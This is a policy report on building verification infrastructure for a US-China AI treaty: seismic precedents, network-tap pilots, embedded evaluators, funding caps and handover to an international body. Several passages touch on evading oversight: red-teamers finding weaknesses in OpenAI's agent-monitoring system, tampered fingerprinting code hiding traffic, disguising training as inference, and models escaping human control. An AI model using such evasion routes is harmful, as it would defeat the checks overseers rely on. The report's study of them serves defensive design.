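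Private foundations and individual donors paid the American costs, and seismologists from universities in California, Colorado and Nevada did much of the work. Yevgeny Velikhov, the Academy's vice-president and an adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, pushed the project through despite resistance from the Soviet military. The first station was running about six weeks after the signing, at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the test site. The team began with simple surface instruments, opened two more stations and later lowered more sensitive seismometers into boreholes.

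The Kazakh sites had very little seismic noise, and the local rock carried high-frequency vibrations well, so instruments inside the country could detect much smaller explosions than distant instruments could. In September 1987 Soviet scientists set off chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tonnes to test the network, and the stations recorded them. The largest was a fiftieth of a kiloton, while the limit on underground nuclear tests was 150 kilotons.

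The stations did not record any Soviet nuclear tests, however, because testing did not resume until February 1987, and the Americans then had to switch off their instruments during each explosion.

Gorbachev gained good publicity and could point to the Americans in Kazakhstan as proof that he would accept inspection. The Reagan administration continued testing, and would let Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada stations only if Moscow also accepted a demonstration of CORRTEX, the cable method that Washington preferred. Moscow declined. But in August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to suspend most American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union also refrained and accepted monitoring on its territory. House leaders dropped the measure before the Reykjavik summit that October.

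The project made it harder to argue that Moscow would never admit foreign instruments, though it did not end nuclear testing. It also gave American and Soviet scientists practice in working together before the official Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, and a consortium of American universities later extended the seismic network. In July 1989 NRDC and the Academy took radiation detectors aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea and detected the nuclear warhead on one of its missiles. How much these projects influenced either government is hard to say, since Gorbachev wanted an agreement anyway.

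Anyone building AI verification infrastructure would have to work closer to the secrets than NRDC's seismometers, which were 200 kilometres away. NRDC also had a partner in Velikhov, a scientist at a state institution who could speak directly to the Soviet leader. A foreign nonprofit without such a partner in China might sign an agreement and still never be allowed into the site.

### The pilots in Sheffield and elsewhere

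The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, held a two-day workshop on AI verification in Berkeley, California. About 40 people attended from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits.

Much of the workshop was about cheap demonstrations. Participants thought engineers could build a small system from off-the-shelf parts and still learn things that would apply to treaty equipment. A tap could use a programmable network card or a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The network card is easier to experiment with, but the FPGA offers better security.

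The participants also found a possible conflict between securing a data centre and verifying its work. A data centre built to resist attacks by the most capable states may have to encrypt its network traffic, which would make it harder to match a tap's record of that traffic to the declared work. They discussed ways around this. They did not agree on how far working equipment would change political leaders' minds.

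Amodo is already building a pilot that uses network taps and a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo checks declared work with DiFR ("divergence from reference"), a method that Adam Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025. The verifier runs the declared model with the same random seed as the prover and measures how far the recorded answer departs from the expected one. Rounding causes small departures, but larger ones suggest that the prover ran a different model. In the 2025 tests, about 300 tokens of output, or a few paragraphs, were enough to reveal that a provider had compressed its model to four-bit numbers.

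DiFR is good at catching a substituted model, but it cannot find a training run that the prover never declared. Amodo is also working on power analysis and memory wipes, which could help find such runs. In a memory wipe, the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for it back, which leaves no room to store a hidden model.

Amodo's description of Lucid Computing's H100 test site does not name the government that funds the red team there, a detail a Chinese official would want to know. Neither firm appears to have published results by early December 2026, four months after Amodo described the two projects, so outsiders know what equipment the firms have assembled but not how well it works. The most useful figures would be how often the check rejects honest work and how much disguised work it misses. A single rack also has only a few dozen chips, so success there would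 not show that the method works on a cluster of thousands.

Developers usually let outside evaluators question a model and read its answers, but not examine its training data or weights. OpenMined, working with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, has demonstrated an approach that Harack argues could allow much deeper checks, such as proving that training data contain no dangerous knowledge. Harack also argues that companies could use it at scale today.

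That seems reasonable for commercial models. But all three organisations had agreed to cooperate, and the demonstration did not have to withstand an attack by a hostile state.

### Outside staff inside AI companies

AI companies have also started to admit embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who have continuing access to a company much like an employee's. Amodei wants these evaluators to check whether a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

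Supporters argue that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so a test shortly before release could not have caught them. Apollo is preparing to do embedded evaluation, so it has an interest in the argument.

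Anthropic committed to the practice in September 2026, and the next month it began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and to hold no shares in the company they examine. The six-person METR team uses Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require the team to remove some sensitive findings from its reports.

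METR also spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took about two and a half full-time staff and some fifteen interviews, and METR accepted no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

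METR learned things through its access that the public could not know. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the effect of AI on its research below a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic called a factor above two plausible in the private version, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

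Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. However, METR had secured the right to say when a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

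For a treaty, a more serious weakness is that Anthropic supplied the records and could turn down requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. The Chinese government would have little reason to rely on a redacted American report about an American company.

Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are talking about verification and auditing before the science can support them. Companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to test, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Claims about computing, such as which model a cluster ran, are easier to state precisely and check.

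Embedded staff could still help the people who build verification equipment by comparing a cluster's declared jobs with what its operators say they are doing, learning which faults occur in ordinary use, and noticing any cluster the company had not declared. But embedded staff would be useful only if the company's own employees felt free to talk to them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three people from its safety team: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on OpenAI's side of it; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

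OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published the details.

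The three researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, and he replies that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email, which the company had let her do for recruiting. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three said they feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing METR's access (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

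The public evidence does not show which account is right. The relationship with METR did not collapse at once. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. But the exercise may have taken place before the dismissals, so it is weak evidence about later access.

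Whoever is right, the case shows how an evaluator can lose information even when it still has access to the building. An employee who fears dismissal will answer questions more cautiously, and the evaluator may never learn what the employee left out.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR could restrain a company even if METR's staff spoke freely. METR is small, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

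METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. But the objection about access is right, and it undermines Amodei's comparison with banks, because bank supervisors have legal powers of entry. Legislation could give AI evaluators the same powers, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for a law. Until such a law passes, an outside group can ask for a fixed term of access, several contacts inside the company, and a promise that the company will publish its reasons if it ends access early.

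Amodo can avoid the problem for now by running experiments on its own rack, but will face it once it needs to test a tap on a large commercial cluster.

### Small teams against state attackers

Universities, nonprofits and small engineering firms have little procedural legitimacy, because no government has consented to their work and only their own boards or owners can dismiss their leaders. They can earn legitimacy through performance instead, by publishing their designs and test results, including failures. They have an advantage here over a classified laboratory, which can't publish as freely.

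Engineers at these groups know the subject as well as anyone, but their organisations are small. A team of five may depend on one person for its cryptography and another for its chip design, and losing either could delay the work for months. Few such groups have a guarded site where two governments could leave equipment, and none has an intelligence service to test its devices by attacking them.

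These organisations also have to defend themselves against attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from the first half of the year. In March attackers stole a key to publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an opening it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes it lost nothing sensitive and treated both incidents as near-misses. A firm designing taps for Chinese and American data centres would attract much more capable attackers.

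Publishing a design makes it pointless to steal, but an intruder could still alter it. A small change to the code that computes fingerprints might let a state hide its traffic from every tap that uses that code. The firm could reduce this risk by asking separate teams in several countries to compile the software and compare the results, as the makers of some security programs already do. This would catch changes made during compilation, but not a flaw someone slipped into the published source code.

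### A small circle of funders

In August 2026 METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million in six months. That is more than three times Milton's highest estimate of annual spending on technical research for international coordination, so donors evidently have money for this general kind of work. METR will spend it on evaluating models, monitoring systems and investigating incidents rather than on network taps.

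Few donors make large grants. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress, lists in *Funders* more than $26 million in grants during 2026 from one donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). That total includes $22.7 million in general support in October and $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, which could one day help a verifier look for undeclared sites. If one large donor lost interest in such work or decided that verification was hopeless, several organisations could lose funding in the same year.

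Some of these donors also have ties to the AI industry. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Coefficient Giving's main backers, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, led that round. There is no sign that either man has tried to weaken a check on Anthropic, but a Chinese official looking for American commercial influence would quickly find these links, so a builder who took money from either source should disclose them first.

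METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes a grant through an initiative that gathers money from many wealthy donors and also supported the think tank RAND. METR does not accept donations from employees of leading AI companies, or donations made at their direction. A verification group could adopt a similar rule and cap any one donor's share of its budget. With a 30% cap, it would need at least four donors, and losing the largest would leave it with at least 70% of its income.

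Donors have less influence over a start-up, but its owners may sell it. A chipmaker or AI company could buy a firm like Lucid just as governments came to depend on its tools, and the new owner would control the tools used to check its own products. If the firm had already published its designs under an irrevocable licence, another team could at least continue the work.

### Finding Chinese partners

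Private groups can talk across borders more easily than governments can, because their meetings don't commit anyone to anything. Chinese and Western scientists have met several times for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they called for red lines that others could verify. American, European and Chinese researchers, rather than officials, also wrote the joint paper of November 2026.

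Building equipment together is harder, partly because mainland China has almost no specialists in treaty verification. Participants in the Berkeley workshop described its wider AI safety community as small but growing. Some Chinese engineers already do related work under another name. Moonshot AI, for example, publishes a tool that tests whether other firms are running its Kimi models faithfully. The tool works because anyone can download those models and compare the answers. Moonshot's engineers already deal with substituted models and rounding errors, as Amodo's engineers do.

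American and Chinese rules would both restrict a joint project.

| Rule | What it means for a joint project |
|---|---|
| US licences for advanced chips and some powerful FPGAs | An American firm may be unable to send its own prototype to a Chinese laboratory |
| US rule on "deemed exports" | Showing controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in California can count as exporting it to China |
| US Entity List | Supplying a listed institution with controlled goods or technology needs a licence, which Washington often refuses |
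| Chinese law on foreign nonprofits | A foreign group must register, or work through an approved Chinese partner, before it operates in mainland China |
| Chinese rules on security flaws | A researcher may report an unpublished flaw to a product's supplier but not to other foreign organisations |

The US government has already put one natural partner, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on the Entity List. It did so a year after the academy helped host a dialogue on AI safety in March 2024.

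American rules leave more room for open research, because they generally do not cover published information or the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish. A university can lose this exemption if it accepts secret material or lets a sponsor block publication. If an American intelligence agency shared its attack methods to help with a university's tap, the university might no longer be able to discuss the tap with Chinese colleagues. A builder who wants both the agency's help and open discussion would have to keep the agency's work separate from the published design.

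A first project could stay within these limits by exchanging no hardware. An American or British university could publish the software that fingerprints and re-runs declared work, and a Chinese university could write its own version, run it on Chinese chips and try to break both. Under China's rules, the university that wrote the software would be its supplier, so the Chinese team could report any flaw to it directly. The Chinese engineers would also be the first members of a Chinese verification team.

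## Dividing the work, paying for it and handing it over

None of the five candidates could do every job well. Two universities, for example, could exchange verification software cheaply, but they could not guard a neutral data centre or simulate an attack by a foreign intelligence service. A government that wants the work to start has to divide it among several builders, pay them without letting any one donor steer the results, and decide early how each builder will hand over control.

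### A builder for each component

The choices below exclude any candidate that falls clearly short on one of the four tests, however well it does on the others.

| Component | Best placed | Runner-up | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and code | Universities, nonprofits and small firms | National AI institutes | They can publish everything, and a rival can rebuild the software itself |
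| Network taps and power meters | Small engineering firms, at least one in each bloc | National AI institutes | An open design matters more than who made it |
| Test clusters | National AI institutes | Cloud providers | An institute can host foreign engineers and has no AI customers to protect |
| Red teams | Government laboratories in each bloc | Universities | Only a state can fully imitate a state attacker |
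| Chip register | Provisional secretariat | Coalition of middle powers | Export-control officers must not run it |
| Neutral data centre | Provisional secretariat | Coalition that includes both rivals | Both sides must guard it and share its management |
| Inspectors and governing body | Provisional secretariat | Coalition that includes both rivals | Both sides need a say in who inspects and when |
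| On-chip mechanisms | None yet | Chipmakers, with a second supplier | Chipmakers can build them, but a rival has little reason to believe the results |

Universities and small firms lead on the components that can start now. The secretariat, which does not exist yet, would lead on those that need lasting trust. Chipmakers and cloud providers do not lead on any component, but other builders will need information from them.

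The choice of builder is closest for network taps. A small firm can publish more freely than a government laboratory but is worse at protecting its code from intruders. A government that worries more about sabotage than secrecy could reasonably put the institutes first.

### Five stages, each with a test to pass

The test-ban secretariat planned its data centre in Vienna in phases with set tasks but no exact dates, according to CTBTO (2013), a history of the secretariat's first 15 years. The data centre reached most of its milestones on time. The secretariat also aimed to complete its worldwide network of monitoring stations within three years, a target the same history calls unfeasible. Builders of AI verification infrastructure could follow the data centre's example and move to the next stage when they pass a test rather than when a deadline arrives.

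| Stage | Work | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open methods | Publish software that fingerprints and re-runs AI work | Two teams from different blocs, using separately written software, find the same false records in a blind trial |
| 2. Pilots | Run taps and power meters on real clusters | Fewer than one honest record in 100,000 fails, at full network speed |
| 3. Joint red-team trials | Each side attacks the design and tries to disguise training as inference | Neither side can hide a large training run, and each government names a site where it would admit the device |
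| 4. Secure sites | Build one small site that both sides guard | The site settles a series of staged disputes without revealing secrets planted by the host |
| 5. Standing body | Certify equipment, keep records and train inspectors | An agreement takes effect and its own organisation takes over |

The second condition has to be strict because inspectors check many records. If one honest record in 10,000 fails by accident, an inspector who checks 3,200 records from an honest data centre has a 27% chance of at least one false alarm. With a failure rate of one in 100,000, the chance falls to about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a pilot would need to check roughly 300,000 honest records with no failures.

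The third condition is partly political, because only a government can say that it would let a tap into a particular building, even after engineers have tried and failed to break the tap. If the government refuses, the builders will find out before anyone has paid for a secure site.

These conditions could also let one government stall the project by never sending a team. If no Chinese laboratory has joined after a year, a Brazilian or Singaporean one could take its place so that the pilots can go ahead. The builders should still keep the record format open to change, and they should not call the third stage a joint trial unless Chinese attackers take part. Research for later stages can begin early, since the conditions are meant to hold back only large purchases and final designs.

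### An illustrative three-year budget

The budget below covers the first three stages. It is a worked example, not an estimate from any government or builder.

| Cost, £ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and researchers | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 15.0 |
| Test clusters | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| Prototype taps and power meters | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Outside red teams and rewards for finding flaws | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
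| Training, travel and translation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Administration, legal advice and audit | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Reserve of 20% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| Total | 9.6 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 41.4 |

It rests on these assumptions:

- The builders employ 15 people in the first year, 25 in the second and 35 in the third. Each costs £200,000 a year, including taxes and office space.
- They buy one rack of AI chips in the first year and another, in a different bloc, in the second. Each costs £2.5 million, plus £500,000 a year for power and hosting.
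- They make 100 prototype devices at an average of £25,000 each.
- Governments pay for any attacks by their own intelligence agencies.
- The last three lines above the reserve are round guesses, and there is no inflation.

The total is nearly three times £15 million, Milton's upper estimate of what the whole field has spent on this research so far, but it is still small for a verification project. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported that the test-ban secretariat had a budget of $28 million for its first nine months. That is roughly three times the first-year rate of spending here, even before adjusting for inflation, though the secretariat already had a signed treaty and a list of stations to build.

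Salaries are the most important assumption. If the engineers cost £350,000 each, which is plausible for people AI companies also want to hire, the total rises to about £55 million. Money alone may not be enough. Milton counted fewer than three verification projects with more than five full-time staff, so a plan for 35 people has to include training them.

The budget leaves out the neutral data centre and mass production of the taps. A million taps would cost £2.5 billion even at a tenth of the prototype price, which is a strong reason to finish the red-team trials before ordering them.

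### How large a share should one donor pay?

Governments could agree to share these costs before they agree on any rule for AI. Harack and colleagues say that agreements to pool resources can be verified today, because a joint institution normally gives its members enough information to see how it uses the money. One precedent they cite is the European Coal and Steel Community, which involved its members' core interests.

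If the United States, China, Japan, Germany and Britain split the £41.4 million cost, they could use the United Nations scale, which depends mainly on the size of each economy. It currently assigns 22% of the UN's regular budget to the United States and 20% to China. Both shares would be much larger with only five countries paying.

| Contribution rule | Largest donor's share | Share of the United States and its three allies |
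|---|---|---|
| The other four pay £2 million each and the United States pays the rest | 81% | 95% |
| UN scale, adjusted to five members | 38% | 66% |
| UN scale with a cap of 30% per donor | 30% | 70% |
| Equal shares | 20% | 80% |

Equal shares limit the largest donor most, but the United States and its three allies would together pay four-fifths of the budget. The 30% cap also raises their combined share, because the allies have to make up what the United States and China no longer pay. A cap on individual donors therefore cannot balance two blocs of unequal size. Adding members from outside the American alliance would help, but it would be simpler to separate votes from payments and give China as much say on technical decisions as the other four members combined.

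A cap should also treat connected donors as one. Otherwise, a company, its founder's charity and a fund its employees control could each give 25% and stay below the limit.

*An IAEA for AI*, the open letter that asks Anthropic for a first gift of about $1 billion, proposes another safeguard. An escrow agent would hold the money until a certain number of other contributors had joined, though the letter doesn't specify how many. This would protect Anthropic from paying alone and put pressure on other companies to follow.

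Counting contributors does not limit anyone's share. If nine others gave $50 million each, Anthropic would still have supplied 69% of the money. To bring its share down to 30%, the others would have to give about $2.3 billion. It would be better for the escrow agent to release about 43 pence of the first donor's money for every pound that others had already paid. If they had paid £14 million, the agent would release £6 million, and the first donor's share would never exceed 30%.

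An escrow agreement would also need a date for returning unused money and should not let the donor withdraw over an unwelcome test result. The proposed gift is about 18 times the three-year budget above. A young organisation with that much money would be tempted to buy equipment before it knew what to check.

### What earmarking does to the World Health Organization

The letter acknowledges the danger of relying on a large donor and mentions long-standing concern about the Gates Foundation's influence as one of the biggest funders of the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's finances also show how donors can steer an organisation by attaching conditions to their money.

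Member states pay WHO annual dues, which WHO's *Assessed contributions* describes as predictable money that reduces dependence on a narrow group of donors. Governments, foundations and others also make voluntary contributions. WHO calls these "core" if it can spend them freely and "specified" if the donor has earmarked them.

Dues made up only 16% of WHO's approved budget in 2020–21. According to WHO, members agreed in 2022 to raise them in steps to half of the core budget by 2030–31. Health Policy Watch's *Nations approve WHO membership fee increase as US exit squeezes budget* puts them at 40% of the $4.2 billion base budget for 2026–27. That may be too high, because Devex's *WHO grapples with deepening funding shortfall* describes earlier internal figures with "over $1 billion" in dues, which could be as little as a quarter of the budget.

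An organisation can have nearly all the money it needs and still be unable to pay for its priorities. By March 2025, WHO had received or expected 96% of its base budget for 2024–25. But WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) explains that members were paying their dues more slowly, so WHO relied more on tightly earmarked gifts and found it harder to move money where it was needed. Health Policy Watch reported that during a later budget debate, WHO staff urged countries not to pull the organisation in other directions with earmarked funding. Donors influence which work gets done, though none of this proves that they have changed WHO's scientific findings.

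The same could happen to an AI verification project without any donor acting in bad faith. An American agency might pay only for chip tracking, and an AI company only for checks on finished models. The search for secret training runs might then get no funding. If only 16% of the illustrative budget came without conditions, the builder would have about £2.2 million a year for work that no donor had chosen, which would pay for 11 engineers but no equipment. A sensible rule would require at least half of each donor's gift to come without conditions, and would let the builder refuse the rest.

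Gifts of equipment are also a form of earmarking. In October 2026 Nvidia pledged $250 million over five years to British AI safety research. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, reports that the gift is computing time through Nvidia's own cloud partners, and that the terms were not yet agreed. A verification team that depended on such a gift would learn a lot about Nvidia's chips but very little about Huawei's. The team should count donated computing towards the cap at its market price, and use other money to buy time on Chinese chips.

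### A lawsuit against companies that cooperate

AI companies are competitors, so setting up a joint fund to solve the funding problem could bring them into conflict with antitrust law, which forbids agreements that reduce competition.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. On 12 September, Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs call this an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying customers across the United States (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

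Public statements of support fall short of a binding deal, and the plaintiffs still have to prove that one existed. In the essay, Amodei had recognised the legal difficulty and asked for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work.

Paying for a network tap is very different from agreeing to delay a product. American antitrust law is also fairly lenient towards joint research. Companies that notify the authorities of a research venture can limit their liability to single damages instead of triple. But a joint fund would bring rivals together regularly, and its committee might need to know when each company planned its next training run. A plaintiff could argue that the companies used those meetings to coordinate a slowdown.

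It would be safer for each company to pay separately into a fund that an independent board controls. Companies would send technical comments in writing, the board would publish them, and nobody would discuss prices or release dates. A government could also set the contributions by law, since the plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

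The US government has already brought the companies together once since the lawsuit. In late September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But informal government approval does not by itself exempt companies from antitrust law, and a fund set up under such an accord would have to persuade Beijing that the White House did not control it.

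### From Arlington to Vienna

The prototype International Data Centre is the closest precedent for handing a national project to an international body. The United States built it in Arlington, Virginia, to collect and analyse readings from monitoring stations around the world. It opened in 1995 for the Group of Scientific Experts' third trial, a year before governments signed the test-ban treaty.

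The prototype's site was hardly neutral, since it shared premises with a monitoring centre that belonged to a US Defense Department agency. Porth (1999), in *Sensor stations relay real-time nuclear test data*, describes the prototype as part of an American commitment to develop a system and turn it over to the treaty organisation by the summer of 2001. By October 1999 it was receiving data from about 110 stations and had detected more than 82,000 events, most of them earthquakes, and 13 nuclear tests. All its data were on a public website, and the programme's director said that every state had a right to the software as well.

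The handover began in late 1996, when the Arlington staff drew up requirements for a permanent data centre on two floors of an office building in Vienna. The new secretariat opened in March 1997 and hired its first data-centre employee in the middle of that year. Austria paid to convert the building, and the secretariat bought its own computers. The secretariat also sent ten trainees from ten countries to Arlington, and the two centres agreed on a transition plan. The Commission's 1997 budget included a communications line between Arlington and Vienna, according to an early CTBTO document.

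CTBTO describes how the system then moved in parts:

- In May 1998 Vienna installed the first package of software and began receiving live data from 63 sites through Arlington. Staff from both centres tested the package together in June.
- In May 1999 the second package arrived, three months late, because the US government first had to resolve questions about exporting it. That year Vienna took control of all changes to its monitoring software.
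- In February 2000 Vienna began sending data and analysis to member states regularly. It stopped relying on Arlington to pass on station data, took over routine management of the stations, and compared its own results with Arlington's to find mistakes.
- In 2001 Vienna installed the third and last package.

The transfer took about four years from the secretariat's opening. It continued after the US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, five days after the Defense Department (1999) had invited journalists to see the prototype at work. The United States therefore kept its commitment after a serious political defeat, though the same administration was still in office.

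The secretariat in Vienna gained control of the system but still depended on the United States. American operators were due to maintain 38 of the 321 monitoring stations, and the United States remained a major source of funding. The secretariat also still used American software, including the new version that national centres were testing in 2025. This dependence is tolerable because member states receive the raw data and can analyse them with their own programs. An AI verification secretariat would be in a much weaker position if it depended on American engineers to unlock its network taps.

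The Arlington handover was also easier than a handover of AI verification infrastructure would be. Governments had signed a treaty, seismologists had spent 20 years agreeing on methods, and the organisation receiving the system existed for most of the transfer.

### Terms to settle before the work starts

The three-month export delay is a good reason to settle access to the design before anyone pays for a prototype. By then, the builder should have placed the full design, source code, build instructions and test results under a licence it cannot withdraw. It should also have obtained any export permission it needs, because a refusal at that stage would waste a few weeks of planning rather than leave a finished device unusable. Researchers could keep newly found flaws private until the builder has fixed them, but every participating government should learn of them at the same time.

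Copies of the design are of limited use if the first builder keeps the cryptographic keys. A network tap accepts new software only if someone with the right key has signed it. During the trials, each update should need signatures from both sides, so that neither can secretly change the tap. Either side could then block an urgent repair, so each government must be free to disconnect taps on its own territory and report that it has done so. At the handover, the new organisation should create new keys and set every device to reject the old ones, because nobody can prove that the first builder has destroyed all its copies of the old keys.

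A second supplier would show whether the written design is complete. Engineers in another bloc should build a working tap from the documents without help from the original team, and both versions should run on the same traffic so that their results can be compared, as Vienna compared its results with Arlington's. Having two suppliers makes maintenance harder. CTBTO found this when it let host states build monitoring stations with their own money and deduct the cost from their dues. The stations were built quickly, but many had non-standard equipment that was harder to maintain. Common connectors, record formats and spare parts would limit this problem.

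The builder's control needs an end date. Otherwise, the builder could justify staying in charge for as long as governments failed to agree. For a project that starts in 2027, the parties might choose the end of 2031, or a year after the treaty organisation has run the system alone for six months, whichever comes first. If no treaty organisation existed by then, a caretaker named in the original contract would take over the equipment and keys. Funders could extend the date once, by a vote that excluded the builder.

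### Signs that a project is going wrong

The test-ban treaty settled some details too early. It lists the coordinates of every monitoring station, and the secretariat discovered that many were wrong. Governments could not amend the treaty before it took effect, so the Commission had to find a legal way around the text and approve each new location. An AI treaty that named a particular tap or chip could have the same problem within a year or two. The treaty should instead state what a device must prove, and put model numbers in a technical list that members can change.

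Funders and governments should also look for these signs:

- The builder orders equipment in bulk before governments have chosen a single claim for it to check.
- Demonstrations work only on the builder's own cluster, with its own staff in the room.
- A year passes without a published failure. Honest testing of equipment this new would almost certainly find some.
- Engineers from the rival bloc see designs only after the important decisions.
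- One donor's share rises above the cap because others are paying late, and nobody reduces the budget or finds new money.
- The team moves to the next stage after relaxing the condition it failed to meet.
- Only one person or company can sign an update or rebuild the device.
- The handover date moves back, although the receiving staff have never run the system alone.

People inside a project will find it hard to act on such signs, since they may lose their jobs if it stops and would embarrass the ministers who approved the money. An outside auditor with a fixed term and a separate budget could have the power to freeze spending on equipment until the builder had publicly addressed the problem. Salaries would continue during a freeze, because the field has too few engineers to lose a team every time a test goes badly.
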